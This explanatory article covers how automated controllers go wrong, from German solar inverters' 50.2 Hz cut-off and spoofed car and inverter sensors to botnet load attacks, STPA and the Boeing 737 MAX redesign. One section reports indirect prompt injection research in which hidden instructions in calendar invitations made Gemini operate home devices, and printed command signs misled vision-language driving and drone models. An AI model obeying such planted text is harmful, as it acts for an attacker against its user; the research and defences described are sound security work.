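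A random delay prevents the heat pumps from starting together. Cornell uses one in its graduate housing, where simultaneous starts could strain the small local network. In the example of 1,000 houses, suppose each house takes half an hour to warm up and the starting times are spread evenly over an hour. Then at most half the houses are warming up at any moment, drawing 2,500 kilowatts, while the other half draw up to 1,000. The peak falls from 5,000 to about 3,500 kilowatts. However, some houses are either still cold at 7 am or have to start heating earlier, which saves less energy.

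Zhang considers simultaneous starts the easy part of the problem. Even with random delays, the houses need most of their extra heat before sunrise. He therefore recommends much better insulation, because an insulated house cools less overnight and needs less energy to warm up again.

Utilities have also used smart thermostats to reduce peaks in demand. In a demand-response programme, the utility might signal participating customers' thermostats on a cold morning to lower their set points for a while. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), from NRECA, the association of American electric cooperatives, describes a pilot that cut demand by an average of 1.9 kilowatts per home in winter and 0.94 in summer. Six per cent of participants opted out of the winter events and 13 per cent out of the summer ones. *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)*, from Users TCP, reports that a trial with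 the Canadian utility Hydro One found that such programmes reliably shift demand when the utility calls an event. Messages about financial rewards recruited more households than messages about the environment.

A cut of 1.9 kilowatts in each of the 1,000 houses would offset nearly two-thirds of the jump at 6 am. But these results apply only when the utility intervenes, and on other mornings the thermostats follow their own schedules. If the utility ends an intervention by releasing all the thermostats at once, it can create a new peak, so it should stagger their release as well.

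### Why German inverters disconnected at 50.2 hertz

In April 2025, rooftop solar inverters in Spain disconnected together when the voltage rose. Engineers in Germany had already found a similar weakness involving frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in continental Europe.

When a street loses its connection to the rest of the grid, solar inverters that keep supplying power can endanger people who believe the wires are dead. The frequency in a small isolated network tends to drift, so an unusual frequency is a sign that the connection has been lost. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) explains that many small generators disconnect for safety when they detect an unusual frequency.

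German rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on low-voltage networks, including solar plants, to disconnect immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, but by mid-2012 Germany had about 31,000 megawatts of it, according to Michael Döring of the energy consultancy Ecofys, and up to 14,000 megawatts could disconnect at 50.2 Hz. Europe's grid was designed to absorb a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts.

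The 14,000 megawatts is the plants' total capacity, and they would seldom all produce their maximum at once. ENTSO-E's 2014 study treats 6,000 megawatts of such capacity as about 4,500 megawatts of production. At the same ratio, the German plants would have been producing 10,500 megawatts, three and a half times the loss the grid was designed to withstand.

A frequency of 50.2 Hz means generation exceeds demand, so a single inverter that disconnects helps a little. If thousands disconnect at once, they turn the surplus into a shortage and the frequency falls sharply. Other small generators, with thresholds between 49.8 and 49.5 Hz, would then disconnect too and deepen the shortage. At 49 Hz, automatic load shedding starts cutting off customers. ENTSO-E's simulations suggested that, until Germany and Italy had changed their inverters, the first step of load shedding would not prevent a collapse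 when small generators were producing a lot of power.

### How likely the frequency was to reach 50.2 hertz

The danger was small on an ordinary day. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) found that daily swings in demand and the loss of a large export cable each raised the frequency by up to about 0.15 Hz. Together they could raise it by more than 0.2 Hz, but the swings mostly came in the morning and evening, when solar output was low.

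However, the frequency had passed 50.2 Hz in two large disturbances. In September 2003 Italy lost its connection to the rest of the continent and blacked out, which left the remaining countries with surplus power. In November 2006 the European grid split into three areas. Wind farms in the area with surplus power disconnected and reconnected in an uncontrolled way, and some areas came close to collapse.

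ENTSO-E wrote in 2012 that the same event would have become a total blackout with the amount of solar power installed by then. This would be true only in daylight, and both disturbances happened at night, when solar plants produce nothing. Döring's version of the warning refers to similar disturbances on sunny days. The risk was still serious, because the next split could happen during the day.

### Many thresholds instead of one

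Germany changed the rules for new solar plants in 2011 and 2012, but existing plants kept their old settings. FNN, the technical body that wrote the new rules, estimated in its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) that about 315,000 plants needed new settings, at a cost of 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per plant. Döring later put the number of plants at about 400,000.

The German justice ministry publishes the resulting ordinance, *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). It covers low-voltage solar plants above 10 kilowatts that began operating between September 2005 and the end of 2011, as well as some older and larger ones. Local grid companies had to arrange the work and choose the best remedy that did not require a new inverter:

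- If possible, the inverter reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises.
- An inverter that can only switch on or off gets its own cut-off frequency, between 50.25 and 51 Hz. The grid companies had to spread these frequencies evenly over the affected capacity in each region.
- If even this would require a new inverter, the plant is exempt.

Under the usual German rule for gradual reduction, an inverter lowers its output by 40 per cent of its starting value for each hertz above 50.2. If P is the power it was producing at 50.2 Hz and f is the frequency, the new output is

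P × (1 − 0.4 × (f − 50.2))

The table applies this to plants producing 8,000 megawatts. For simplicity, the spread thresholds are at eight frequencies from 50.3 to 51.0 Hz, with 1,000 megawatts at each.

| Frequency | Single cut-off at 50.2 Hz | Spread thresholds | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1 Hz | 8,000 MW | 8,000 MW | 8,000 MW |
| 50.25 Hz | 0 | 8,000 MW | 7,840 MW |
| 50.45 Hz | 0 | 6,000 MW | 7,200 MW |
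| 50.75 Hz | 0 | 3,000 MW | 6,240 MW |

When the inverters' thresholds are spread out, the grid never loses more than 1,000 megawatts in one step. Each step reduces the surplus power, so the frequency may stop rising before it reaches the next threshold. Together, the inverters then behave much like a regulator, although each one simply switches off at its own threshold and has no information about the others.

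The ordinance also covers reconnection. An inverter reconnects at the same frequency at which it disconnected, with no hysteresis to stop it from switching back and forth, so it must wait at least 30 seconds first.

### Three hundred thousand site visits

Nest could update an alarm over the internet, but most of the inverters required a site visit. According to FNN's study, remote maintenance was often possible only for plants well above 100 kilowatts, and installers could deal with an estimated 8,500 to 11,000 plants a month. The ordinance took effect in July 2012 and set the last deadline at the end of 2014, about 29 months later. Even at the faster rate, installers could deal with only about 319,000 plants in that time, fewer than Döring's 400,000.

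The programme ran late. By August 2014 installers had changed about 200,000 plants, and pv magazine (2014) reported that the number of parties involved, from grid companies to inverter makers, had caused delays. In December ENTSO-E expected the German and Italian programmes to finish a year later, or possibly at the end of 2016. pv Europe says that all German solar plants above 10 kilowatts installed before 2012 have now been changed to comply with the ordinance.

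Owners did not pay for this. According to Döring, network charges and a renewable energy levy covered the cost, but owners who refused to cooperate could lose their subsidised tariff. This was a reasonable way to divide the burden, since the owners' inverters had followed the rules when they were installed.

To keep costs down, the ordinance exempted plants of 10 kilowatts or less, which include most solar roofs on single-family houses. It also exempted inverters missing from the grid operators' list of models, according to *System Stability Regulation*, the operators' guidance for local grid companies. These exemptions are acceptable if the grid can withstand suddenly losing all the capacity still set to switch off at 50.2 Hz. In 2014, ENTSO-E set the limit for such a loss at 4,500 megawatts of production, or about 6,000 megawatts of capacity, across continental Europe. It expected 8,182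 megawatts of capacity to remain at the 50.2 Hz setting after the German and Italian programmes, and asked other countries to act too.

Germany also found a weakness at low frequency. Wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27,000 megawatts would have disconnected if the grid's frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid is already short of power, according to the economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*. The government extended the ordinance to about 21,000 of these plants.

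ENTSO-E's draft *System Defence Plan* (2022) counts 10,835 megawatts of capacity across continental Europe that would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz. This is more than the 2014 forecast, perhaps partly because later surveys were more complete. The draft assumes that half of this capacity, about 5,400 megawatts, is producing when wind and solar output is high. In its simulations, Europe's emergency measures could cope with losing that much generation and with a sudden imbalance of up to 5 per cent of demand. But the simulations assume that the grid stays in one piece, and it split in 2003 and 2006.

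The draft also lists a much larger group, 54,796 megawatts of capacity, that would disconnect at 51 Hz. The frequency reaches 51 Hz only after a far more severe disturbance, when the surplus to remove would also be larger. Even so, losing half of that capacity, about 27,000 megawatts, in one step could again turn a surplus into a shortage.

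## False signals fed to sensors on purpose

The German inverters would have reacted to a real rise in frequency, but someone can also make a controller react to a condition that doesn't exist by feeding its sensors a false signal. Researchers have done this to wheel-speed sensors, solar inverters and driver-assistance cameras, and have simulated the consequences for cars and power grids. The best-documented attacks on a power grid used a different method.

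### Breaking in, or deceiving the sensor

An attacker who breaks into a control system can change its program or send commands in an operator's name. Intruders got into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors by tricking staff with fraudulent emails. On 23 December 2015, they disconnected thirty substations for three hours, and about 225,000 customers lost power. A second attack in December 2016 blacked out part of Kyiv for over an hour. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) summarises both attacks.

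An attacker can also leave the controller intact and change its sensor readings. For example, an attacker could turn off a building's heating by holding a candle under the thermostat. The reading would be correct, because the air at the sensor is warm, but the room would stay cold. The attacker could instead raise the reading without warming the air by aiming electromagnetic interference at the sensor. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* counts only the interference as signal injection, because the candle changes the temperature itself.

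The thermostat's program works as designed in both cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes the same point about images projected in front of a car: the model "operates correctly on its input", which the attacker has constructed. Passwords and encryption protect the program and its messages, but they can't correct a reading that was false before the computer received it. However, the attacker usually has to be near the sensor, whereas a break-in over the internet can reach thousands of devices at once.

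### Wheel sensors and solar inverters

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) compares the speed of each wheel with the speed of the car. If one wheel turns much more slowly, it is about to lock and slide, so the system eases the brake on that wheel. *Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2013) showed that a magnetic field could falsify the measured wheel speed.

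Researchers put two Mazda wheel-speed sensors on a test bench, next to a toothed ring that a motor spun to imitate a turning wheel. One sensor recorded the true speed while they interfered with the other. Simple interference changed the reading unpredictably. A more elaborate version cancelled the true signal and made the sensor report almost exactly the speed the researchers had chosen. Their paper gives no success rate.

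The danger to a driver appeared only in a simulation, in which a car braked on ice while its right rear wheel sensor falsely reported a speed of zero. The ABS released the brake on that wheel, the other three wheels slowed down, and the car slid off the road. To attack a real car this way, someone would first have to attach hardware beside the wheel.

*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) seems to contradict this. It proves that a simplified ABS stays safe when an attacker controls only one wheel-speed sensor, but "safe" there means that the wheel doesn't lock at high speed. In the simulated skid, the attacked wheel kept turning because nothing was braking it, so a car could meet this condition and still leave the road.

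Solar inverters have a similar weakness. Many measure current with a Hall sensor, which detects the magnetic field around a wire. If the current is 10 amperes and an outside magnet adds as much field as another 3 amperes would, the controller reads 13 and adjusts its output, although the current hasn't changed. Barua and Al Faruque (2020) demonstrated such an attack on an inverter in *Hall Spoofing*. Their university, UC Irvine (2020), reported that about $50 worth of equipment hidden in a coffee cup could change the output voltage by 32 per cent and raise the real power by 250 per cent.

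Barua and Al Faruque studied the attack's effect on a 2.3-megawatt grid only in simulation, and concluded that it might black out a weak grid. Continental Europe's grid can absorb a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so an attacker would need equipment beside thousands of inverters to threaten it this way. A small separate grid, such as one on an island, is a more plausible target.

### Images and mirrors that make cars brake

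In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X, with two generations of hardware, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver. Both systems treated projected or displayed images ("phantoms") as real objects. In one test, the researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The first version of the paper also reported that phantoms could make a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic. The researchers wrote at the time that nobody had yet encountered such attacks outside research.

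Mobileye told the researchers that this was not a vulnerability, because its camera had seen an image of a sign and recognised it. Tesla declined to comment on a car whose configuration the researchers had altered by switching on its experimental stop-sign recognition. Mobileye's software did recognise the image correctly, but a driver needs to know whether the sign is really there.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks that had worked on academic models against commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

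A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to prevent even one correct detection during the car's entire approach. The same memory could make a false sign more effective, since the car may keep reacting to it after the image has disappeared.

A mirror beside the road can deflect a lidar's laser light so that the sensor records an object where there is none. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports a test of this on a real self-driving vehicle with a safety driver on board. In one arrangement, the phantom object appeared only when the vehicle was a few metres away, and the vehicle immediately made an emergency stop.

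*MirrorGuard* (2026) calculated the danger that mirror attacks pose to traffic behind the vehicle. In every attack, the planning software stopped the vehicle and a simulated following car with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds hit it.

Other results come from simulation alone. *PHANTOM* (2025) used distorted images that look like obstacles from a particular viewpoint. In a driving simulator, the images began to cause false detections when the car was 10 metres away, and always caused them before it was 7 metres away. The paper lists emergency braking and rear-end collisions as risks. But a car at 50 miles per hour (80 km/h) covers 10 metres in less than half a second, and even hard braking slows it by only about 13 km/h in that time. The danger would be greater if the controller kept braking after the car had passed the image.

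The main finding of 2020, that an image or object beside the road can make a working automated vehicle brake unnecessarily, therefore still holds. The mirror tests extend it from cameras to lidar. The 125-millisecond result is less certain today because it applies to the Tesla hardware and software of that time. Success rates against academic models are also a poor guide to how the attacks would affect a car on sale.

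### The dispute over hijacked appliances

An attacker could also manipulate a power grid's controllers by taking over household appliances. Relays and generators would then correctly measure a sudden change in demand that no customer had chosen. The attacker could start many heaters at once, as smart thermostats can already do by accident, and time this to do the most harm.

Attackers have hijacked household devices on this scale before. The Mirai botnet, a network of about 600,000 hijacked devices, flooded internet servers with traffic. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated what a botnet of air conditioners and water heaters could do to a grid. They assumed that an air conditioner draws 1 kilowatt and a water heater 5. A year later Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model of a large North American grid and its automatic protections:

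| Sudden change in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent rise | Polish grid: 263 lines fail and 86 per cent of demand loses power | The frequency settles at 59.875 Hz and no protection acts |
| 10 per cent rise | No comparable case | Load shedding cuts off 5 per cent of demand and the grid stabilises |
| 30 per cent rise | Small model of the western US grid: all generators trip | Load shedding acts three times and the grid splits into areas, without a total blackout |
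| 30 per cent fall | No comparable case | A quarter of generation trips and the frequency returns to nearly 60 Hz |

The two studies modelled grids of very different sizes. Soltan and colleagues needed about 90,000 air conditioners for the 30 per cent rise, which implies a grid of only about 300 megawatts. The grid in Huang's study carried about 82,000 megawatts, so the same rise would take 24 million air conditioners.

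In the Polish simulation, a line failed as soon as it exceeded its rating. Huang and colleagues gave each line a delay before it failed, which depended on the overload, because a moderately overloaded line can stay in service for some time. They also criticised the earlier work for simulating frequency and line flows separately, which leaves out load shedding that would act before the generators tripped.

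Huang's argument about the 1 per cent case is convincing. Operators must keep enough reserve to survive the loss of their largest plant. Texas holds at least 2,700 megawatts for this, while 1 per cent of its peak demand is about 700. If a 1 per cent rise in demand can black out a grid, an ordinary breakdown could too, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model lacked the required reserve. There is some evidence from a real grid. In July 2026, data centres in Virginia removed about as much demand as 3.8 million air conditioners within two minutes, and the grid stayed up, although demand fell rather than rose.

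The larger cases are less certain. In Huang's model, a line tripped only when it carried more than twice its limit, and there were no distance relays. In 2003 a distance relay opened the Sammis-Star line at 120 per cent of its rating, and similar relays spread the blackout. The protection settings in the model were also all correct, whereas some of Spain's generators had incorrect settings in 2025.

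In another of Huang's tests, the attacker raised demand and then cut it sharply, and the frequency levelled off at about 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators trip immediately. But under the paper's settings, generators also trip after 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz or above, so the grid would have survived only if the frequency had fallen below that level within 30 seconds.

Huang and colleagues spread the hijacked appliances evenly over the grid. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) objects that they considered only a few attacks and operating conditions. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, had already tried concentrating the change in demand where the grid was weakest at that moment. They used a standard model of New England's grid with more kinds of protection, including distance relays. Evenly spread attacks still failed nearly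 every time, but concentrated ones often caused a blackout.

Cardenas worked on both studies, so the later result is better read as a limit on the earlier one than as a rebuttal. The later result also depends on scale. The simulated botnet had 150,000 devices of 3 kilowatts each, or 450 megawatts, which is about 7 per cent of demand in the New England model but only about half a per cent in Huang's grid. All of these blackouts are simulated. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely at the time, though they could become more likely.

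Grid operators can prepare for attacks that change demand. In 2019 Soltan and colleagues calculated how to run generators so that no line in a New England test grid would overload if an attacker changed demand by up to 8 per cent. This raised operating costs by at most 2 per cent with one method and 6 per cent with the other. Even 2 per cent is expensive if the operator has to pay it every day, whether or not an attack comes.

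Shekari and colleagues instead changed the load-shedding rule to first cut off customers where the voltage was falling fastest. This made the concentrated attacks much less successful, although engineers would still have to check that the rule works in natural disturbances. Batteries are another option. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) simulated Great Britain's grid in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* and found that the batteries' usefulness depends partly on where they are relative to the attack.

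### Text that becomes an instruction

A false stop sign can trigger only a reaction that the car's designers linked to stop signs. A language model that operates devices is more exposed because it receives its user's requests and the text it reads in the same form, so a sentence in an email or on a wall can act as a command. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker can request any action the model is authorized to take.

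In August 2025 Ben Nassi, who had led the tests with projected images, published *Invitation Is All You Need* with Stav Cohen and Or Yair. They tested Google's Gemini assistant, which can read a user's calendar and operate connected devices at home, by sending calendar invitations that contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitations. In a flat in Tel Aviv, it followed the instructions and switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler.

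The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on a commercial product, using their own set-up. They rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical. This figure reflects their assessment of risk, not the share of attacks that succeed.

The researchers had told Google about the problem before publishing. Google said it knew of no malicious use. Unlike Mobileye, which had seen nothing to fix, Google added filters for suspicious text and began asking users to confirm sensitive actions. The researchers then lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium.

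Printed signs can have the same effect on machines that interpret camera images with a language model. *CHAI* (2025), by Luis Burbano, Alvaro Cardenas and colleagues, tested signs carrying short written commands. The highest success rates were 95.5 per cent against a system that tracks objects from a drone, 81.8 per cent against a driving model and 68.1 per cent for drone landings. These rates came from simulations and recorded images, but the signs also worked in most trials with a small robotic car.

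The driving model was a research system, so the result doesn't show that a robotaxi on the street would obey such a sign. Designers couldn't solve the problem by making cars ignore all text, because the cars would then also ignore notices they should follow, such as a handwritten sign saying a bridge is closed.

### What each defence costs

A controller can check whether a reading is plausible before acting on it. *MirrorGuard* holds back lidar points that could be reflections until it has tested them. In its simulations, this prevented the false stops, and the following car never came closer than 2 metres. The check releases about 95 per cent of a real scan immediately and delays the rest. If some of the delayed points belong to a pedestrian, the car may brake later than it should.

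Nassi and colleagues proposed a detector that examines an object's surface, its surroundings and the light it reflects. It scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But phantoms are rare, so the detector has the same base-rate problem as automatic braking. If it wrongly rejected one real object in a hundred, a car that met 1,000 pedestrians and no phantoms would ignore ten of the pedestrians, unless another check caught the mistake.

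*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes sensors that check for false signals by sending out known signals and comparing the response with the one they expect. A radar, for example, could stop transmitting for an instant at random. If it still receives a signal, that signal comes from someone else's transmitter. The pauses have to be short because the radar can't detect objects during them. Pausing a car's lidar in the same way would not expose a mirror, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own light, which stops during the pause.

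If a car has independent sensors, an attacker must fool more than one of them. A camera may mistake a projected image for a real object, but a lidar can detect that the image has no depth. Extra sensors cost money, though, and designers must decide what the car does when the readings conflict, such as following a majority vote.

A coordinated attack may also defeat this defence. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) added matching false camera and lidar data to driving data, and a detection model that works from lidar data accepted the phantom objects in 342 of 400 attempts. The test covered only that model and did not use a car on the road. Deceiving two sensors on a moving car at the same moment would be harder.

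Asking a person to confirm an action suits the connected home, where a boiler can wait ten seconds. It is useless for ABS or emergency braking, which must act before anyone could answer. People who are asked often also learn to agree without reading, and requests from many machines at once can create a backlog, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco. An assistant could ask only when an instruction comes from a message rather than the user, but it would also ask about a harmless note from a relative who wants the heating on before arriving.

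## How to design sensors, thresholds and limits on action

The routers at Optus and the relays in Ohio caused outages without an attacker or a broken part, by following settings that nobody had checked against the conditions that arose. Designers can look for such conditions before they build a controller and choose sensors, thresholds and limits that make wrong actions rarer or less harmful, though most of these choices also introduce new risks.

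### Four questions about every action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of finding dangerous behaviour in a design, developed by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to use it. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of the controllers, the equipment they operate and the readings they receive. The analyst then takes each action a controller can perform and asks when it would be dangerous if the controller:

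- did not perform it
- performed it
- performed it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or continued it for too long.

In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes are dangerous if they don't engage after landing, engage during take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Leveson and Thomas say every possible unsafe action falls into one of these four categories. The last step is to look for the causes of each unsafe action.

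The same questions apply to a router that isolates itself, as those at Optus did. The router ends its session with the core network when the number of routes exceeds a limit. The hazards are that the router runs out of memory and crashes, and that customers lose service, including emergency calls.

| Question | When it is dangerous | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The router does not disconnect | A flood of routes is filling its memory | Act before the memory is full |
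| The router disconnects | It has memory to spare, or it has no other link to the core | Set the limit from the router's real capacity, and treat the last link differently |
| It disconnects too early or too late | Too early: a brief surge would have passed. Too late: it has already sent the flood on to other routers | Allow a short delay, but check routes before passing them on |
| It stays disconnected too long or too briefly | Too long: the flood is over, but the router waits for a technician. Too briefly: it reconnects during the flood and disconnects again | Reconnect automatically, with a longer wait after each failed attempt |

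The conditions in the second column matter because disconnecting is sometimes the right action. Leveson and Thomas say these conditions should describe the real state of the system, such as "the router has memory to spare". A controller's misreading of that state should be listed among the causes in the last step.

They also tell analysts not to leave out an unsafe action just because a backup exists. An analyst at Optus might otherwise have ignored the second question, expecting other routers to take over.

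The first two requirements in the table conflict if a flood arrives over the router's only link to the core, because the first is to disconnect and the second is to stay connected. STPA doesn't resolve this conflict, but it helps the designer notice it and look for a third response, such as keeping the session open but refusing further routes. A table for one router can also leave out the danger of 90 routers disconnecting together, unless the diagram includes all the routers that receive the same routes.

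### What a search for broken parts misses

Older methods focus on failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a machine, the ways each part can break and the consequences. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can then estimate the probability of the accident. If a router has two power supplies that fail independently, and each is out of order 1 per cent of the time, both will be out of order 0.01 per cent of the time.

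This is a good way to decide whether to buy a second power supply, but it would not reveal that a router with two working power supplies might disconnect itself because its limit is too low.

Leveson and Thomas describe several accidents in which no part broke. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion set off the device. The cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

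The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced brief false signals, which engineers knew about but had not mentioned in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

According to the handbook by the method's own developers, in comparative studies STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. But STPA considers only the worst case and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so it can produce a long list of dangers without showing which to deal with first. Engineers therefore still need failure probabilities, at least for parts that wear out.

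### Two out of three sensors

If one sensor can trigger a protective function, one faulty reading can cause a false trip. A common remedy is to install three sensors and act only when at least two of them indicate danger. Suppose that each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a given day, and that the sensors err independently. If p is this chance, the chance that at least two err on the same day is

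3p² × (1 − p) + p³

This comes to about 0.03 per cent. The table compares this vote with simpler arrangements, assuming each sensor also has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger.

| Arrangement | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trigger the action | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

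With two sensors, the designer can make one kind of error rare only by making the other about twice as common, but adding a third reduces both kinds.

However, sensors often err together. Ice can cover all three, or the same technician can miscalibrate them. Suppose that one tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects all three at once. All three then give a false alarm together 0.1 per cent of the time, causing a false trip despite the vote. Each sensor's other false alarms, which occur 0.9 per cent of the time, are still independent and cause a false trip only about 0.02 per cent of the time. The total is about 0.12 per cent, four times the earlier figure, and the common cause accounts for four-fifths of it.

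More sensors of the same kind would hardly help. With five sensors, of which three must agree, independent errors would cause a false trip less than 0.001 per cent of the time, but the common cause would still add 0.1 per cent. It is better to use sensors that work on different principles, or to have different people calibrate them. But sensors of different kinds may disagree when nothing is wrong, so the designer has to allow for larger differences between their readings.

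The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the rubber ring that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. A backup can thus encourage people to take a risk they would otherwise avoid.

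Voting among sensors also can't correct a bad threshold. In 2003, the relay on the Sammis-Star line measured the overload correctly but had the wrong setting, so three perfect sensors would not have kept the line in service.

### One sensor and repeated commands: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall, the engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the column feel heavier. It does this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acts when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, exceeds a threshold.

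The original MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found that a false high reading could activate MCAS repeatedly. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch that moves the stabilizer electrically, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch.

Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. Suppose a command moves it by 2 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1 degree before releasing the switch. After four rounds of this, the stabilizer is 4 degrees from where it should be. In the accidents, the stabilizer moved so far that the pilots could not compensate with the control column alone.

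A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). In the Lion Air case, a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor, and nobody had detected the error. The FAA's review covers the aircraft's design and leaves airline maintenance and the effectiveness of pilot training to other investigators.

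Boeing changed the system in four main ways:

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One sensor could trigger MCAS | The computer compares two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
| Repetition | MCAS could act again after the pilot used the switch | It acts once, and only a return to a low angle resets it |
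| Size of the movement | A fixed amount each time, with no overall limit | At most 2.5 degrees per event, and an overall limit that lets pilots fly level with the column alone |
| Warning | The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | The alert works on every aircraft |

When the two sensors disagree, the computer can't determine which is right, so it switches MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that this is acceptable because pilots don't need MCAS to fly the aircraft. The FAA still requires MCAS for normal service, since without it the control column would be too light in those unusual manoeuvres, but losing it is much less harmful than leaving it on with a false reading. The margin of 5.5 degrees allows for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the aircraft, and a smaller margin would switch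 MCAS off unnecessarily.

If both readings are within the margin, the computer takes the median of the two readings and its previous result. For example, if the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 7, the computer uses 3. One sensor that swings up and down therefore has little effect.

The comparison would not detect an error that both sensors shared. The FAA therefore required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again, and the sensor repair manual now includes an independent final check. As an exception to the two-sensor rule, MCAS continues to work with one sensor if the computer detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Even if it happened, MCAS could make only one movement of up to 2.5 degrees.

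This limit on authority protects the aircraft even when the sensor checks fail. Leeham News similarly argues that small changes to MCAS were enough to make a wrong activation harmless. Comparing sensors makes wrong activations rarer but can't rule them out.

On 20 October 2026, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 10, a larger version of the MAX with an enhanced system for measuring the angle of attack. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that existing MAX aircraft must have a system for dealing with false readings by October 2029. Pilots must also be able to silence stall and overspeed warnings, which can distract them when a sensor is wrong.

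### When a safe state is safe only for one machine

Designers often let a controller act alone if it can only move the system towards a safe state. Leveson and colleagues describe a human equivalent on aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one. This works because there is little other traffic around a carrier, so an aircraft that flies on and tries again is almost always safe. But at busy airports, some pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots lacked the information to avoid this, so the remedy has to be a change in procedures or runways.

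The data centres in Virginia likewise moved to a state that was safe for each building but not for the grid. A designer therefore has to consider what would happen if every similar machine moved to its safe state at once.

One possible limit is a quota, such as letting no more than 10 of 90 routers disconnect without an engineer's approval. If the flood of routes is real, though, the other 80 may crash while they wait. The routers would also need to exchange messages to know whether the quota was full, and those messages might not get through during an outage.

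### Delays and spread thresholds

A delay prevents false trips from brief disturbances, but it makes protection slower. The heat that builds up in a cable is proportional to the time multiplied by the square of the current. Ignoring cooling, a cable that can carry twice its rated current for 10 seconds can carry four times the rated current for 2.5 seconds and ten times for only 0.4 seconds. A fixed delay of 5 seconds would be safe at twice the rated current but would ruin the cable at four or ten times. The delay should therefore shorten as the danger grows, as it does in ride-through curves for voltage.

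A delay doesn't prevent a common response either. If 90 routers all wait 30 seconds, they will still disconnect together, half a minute later.

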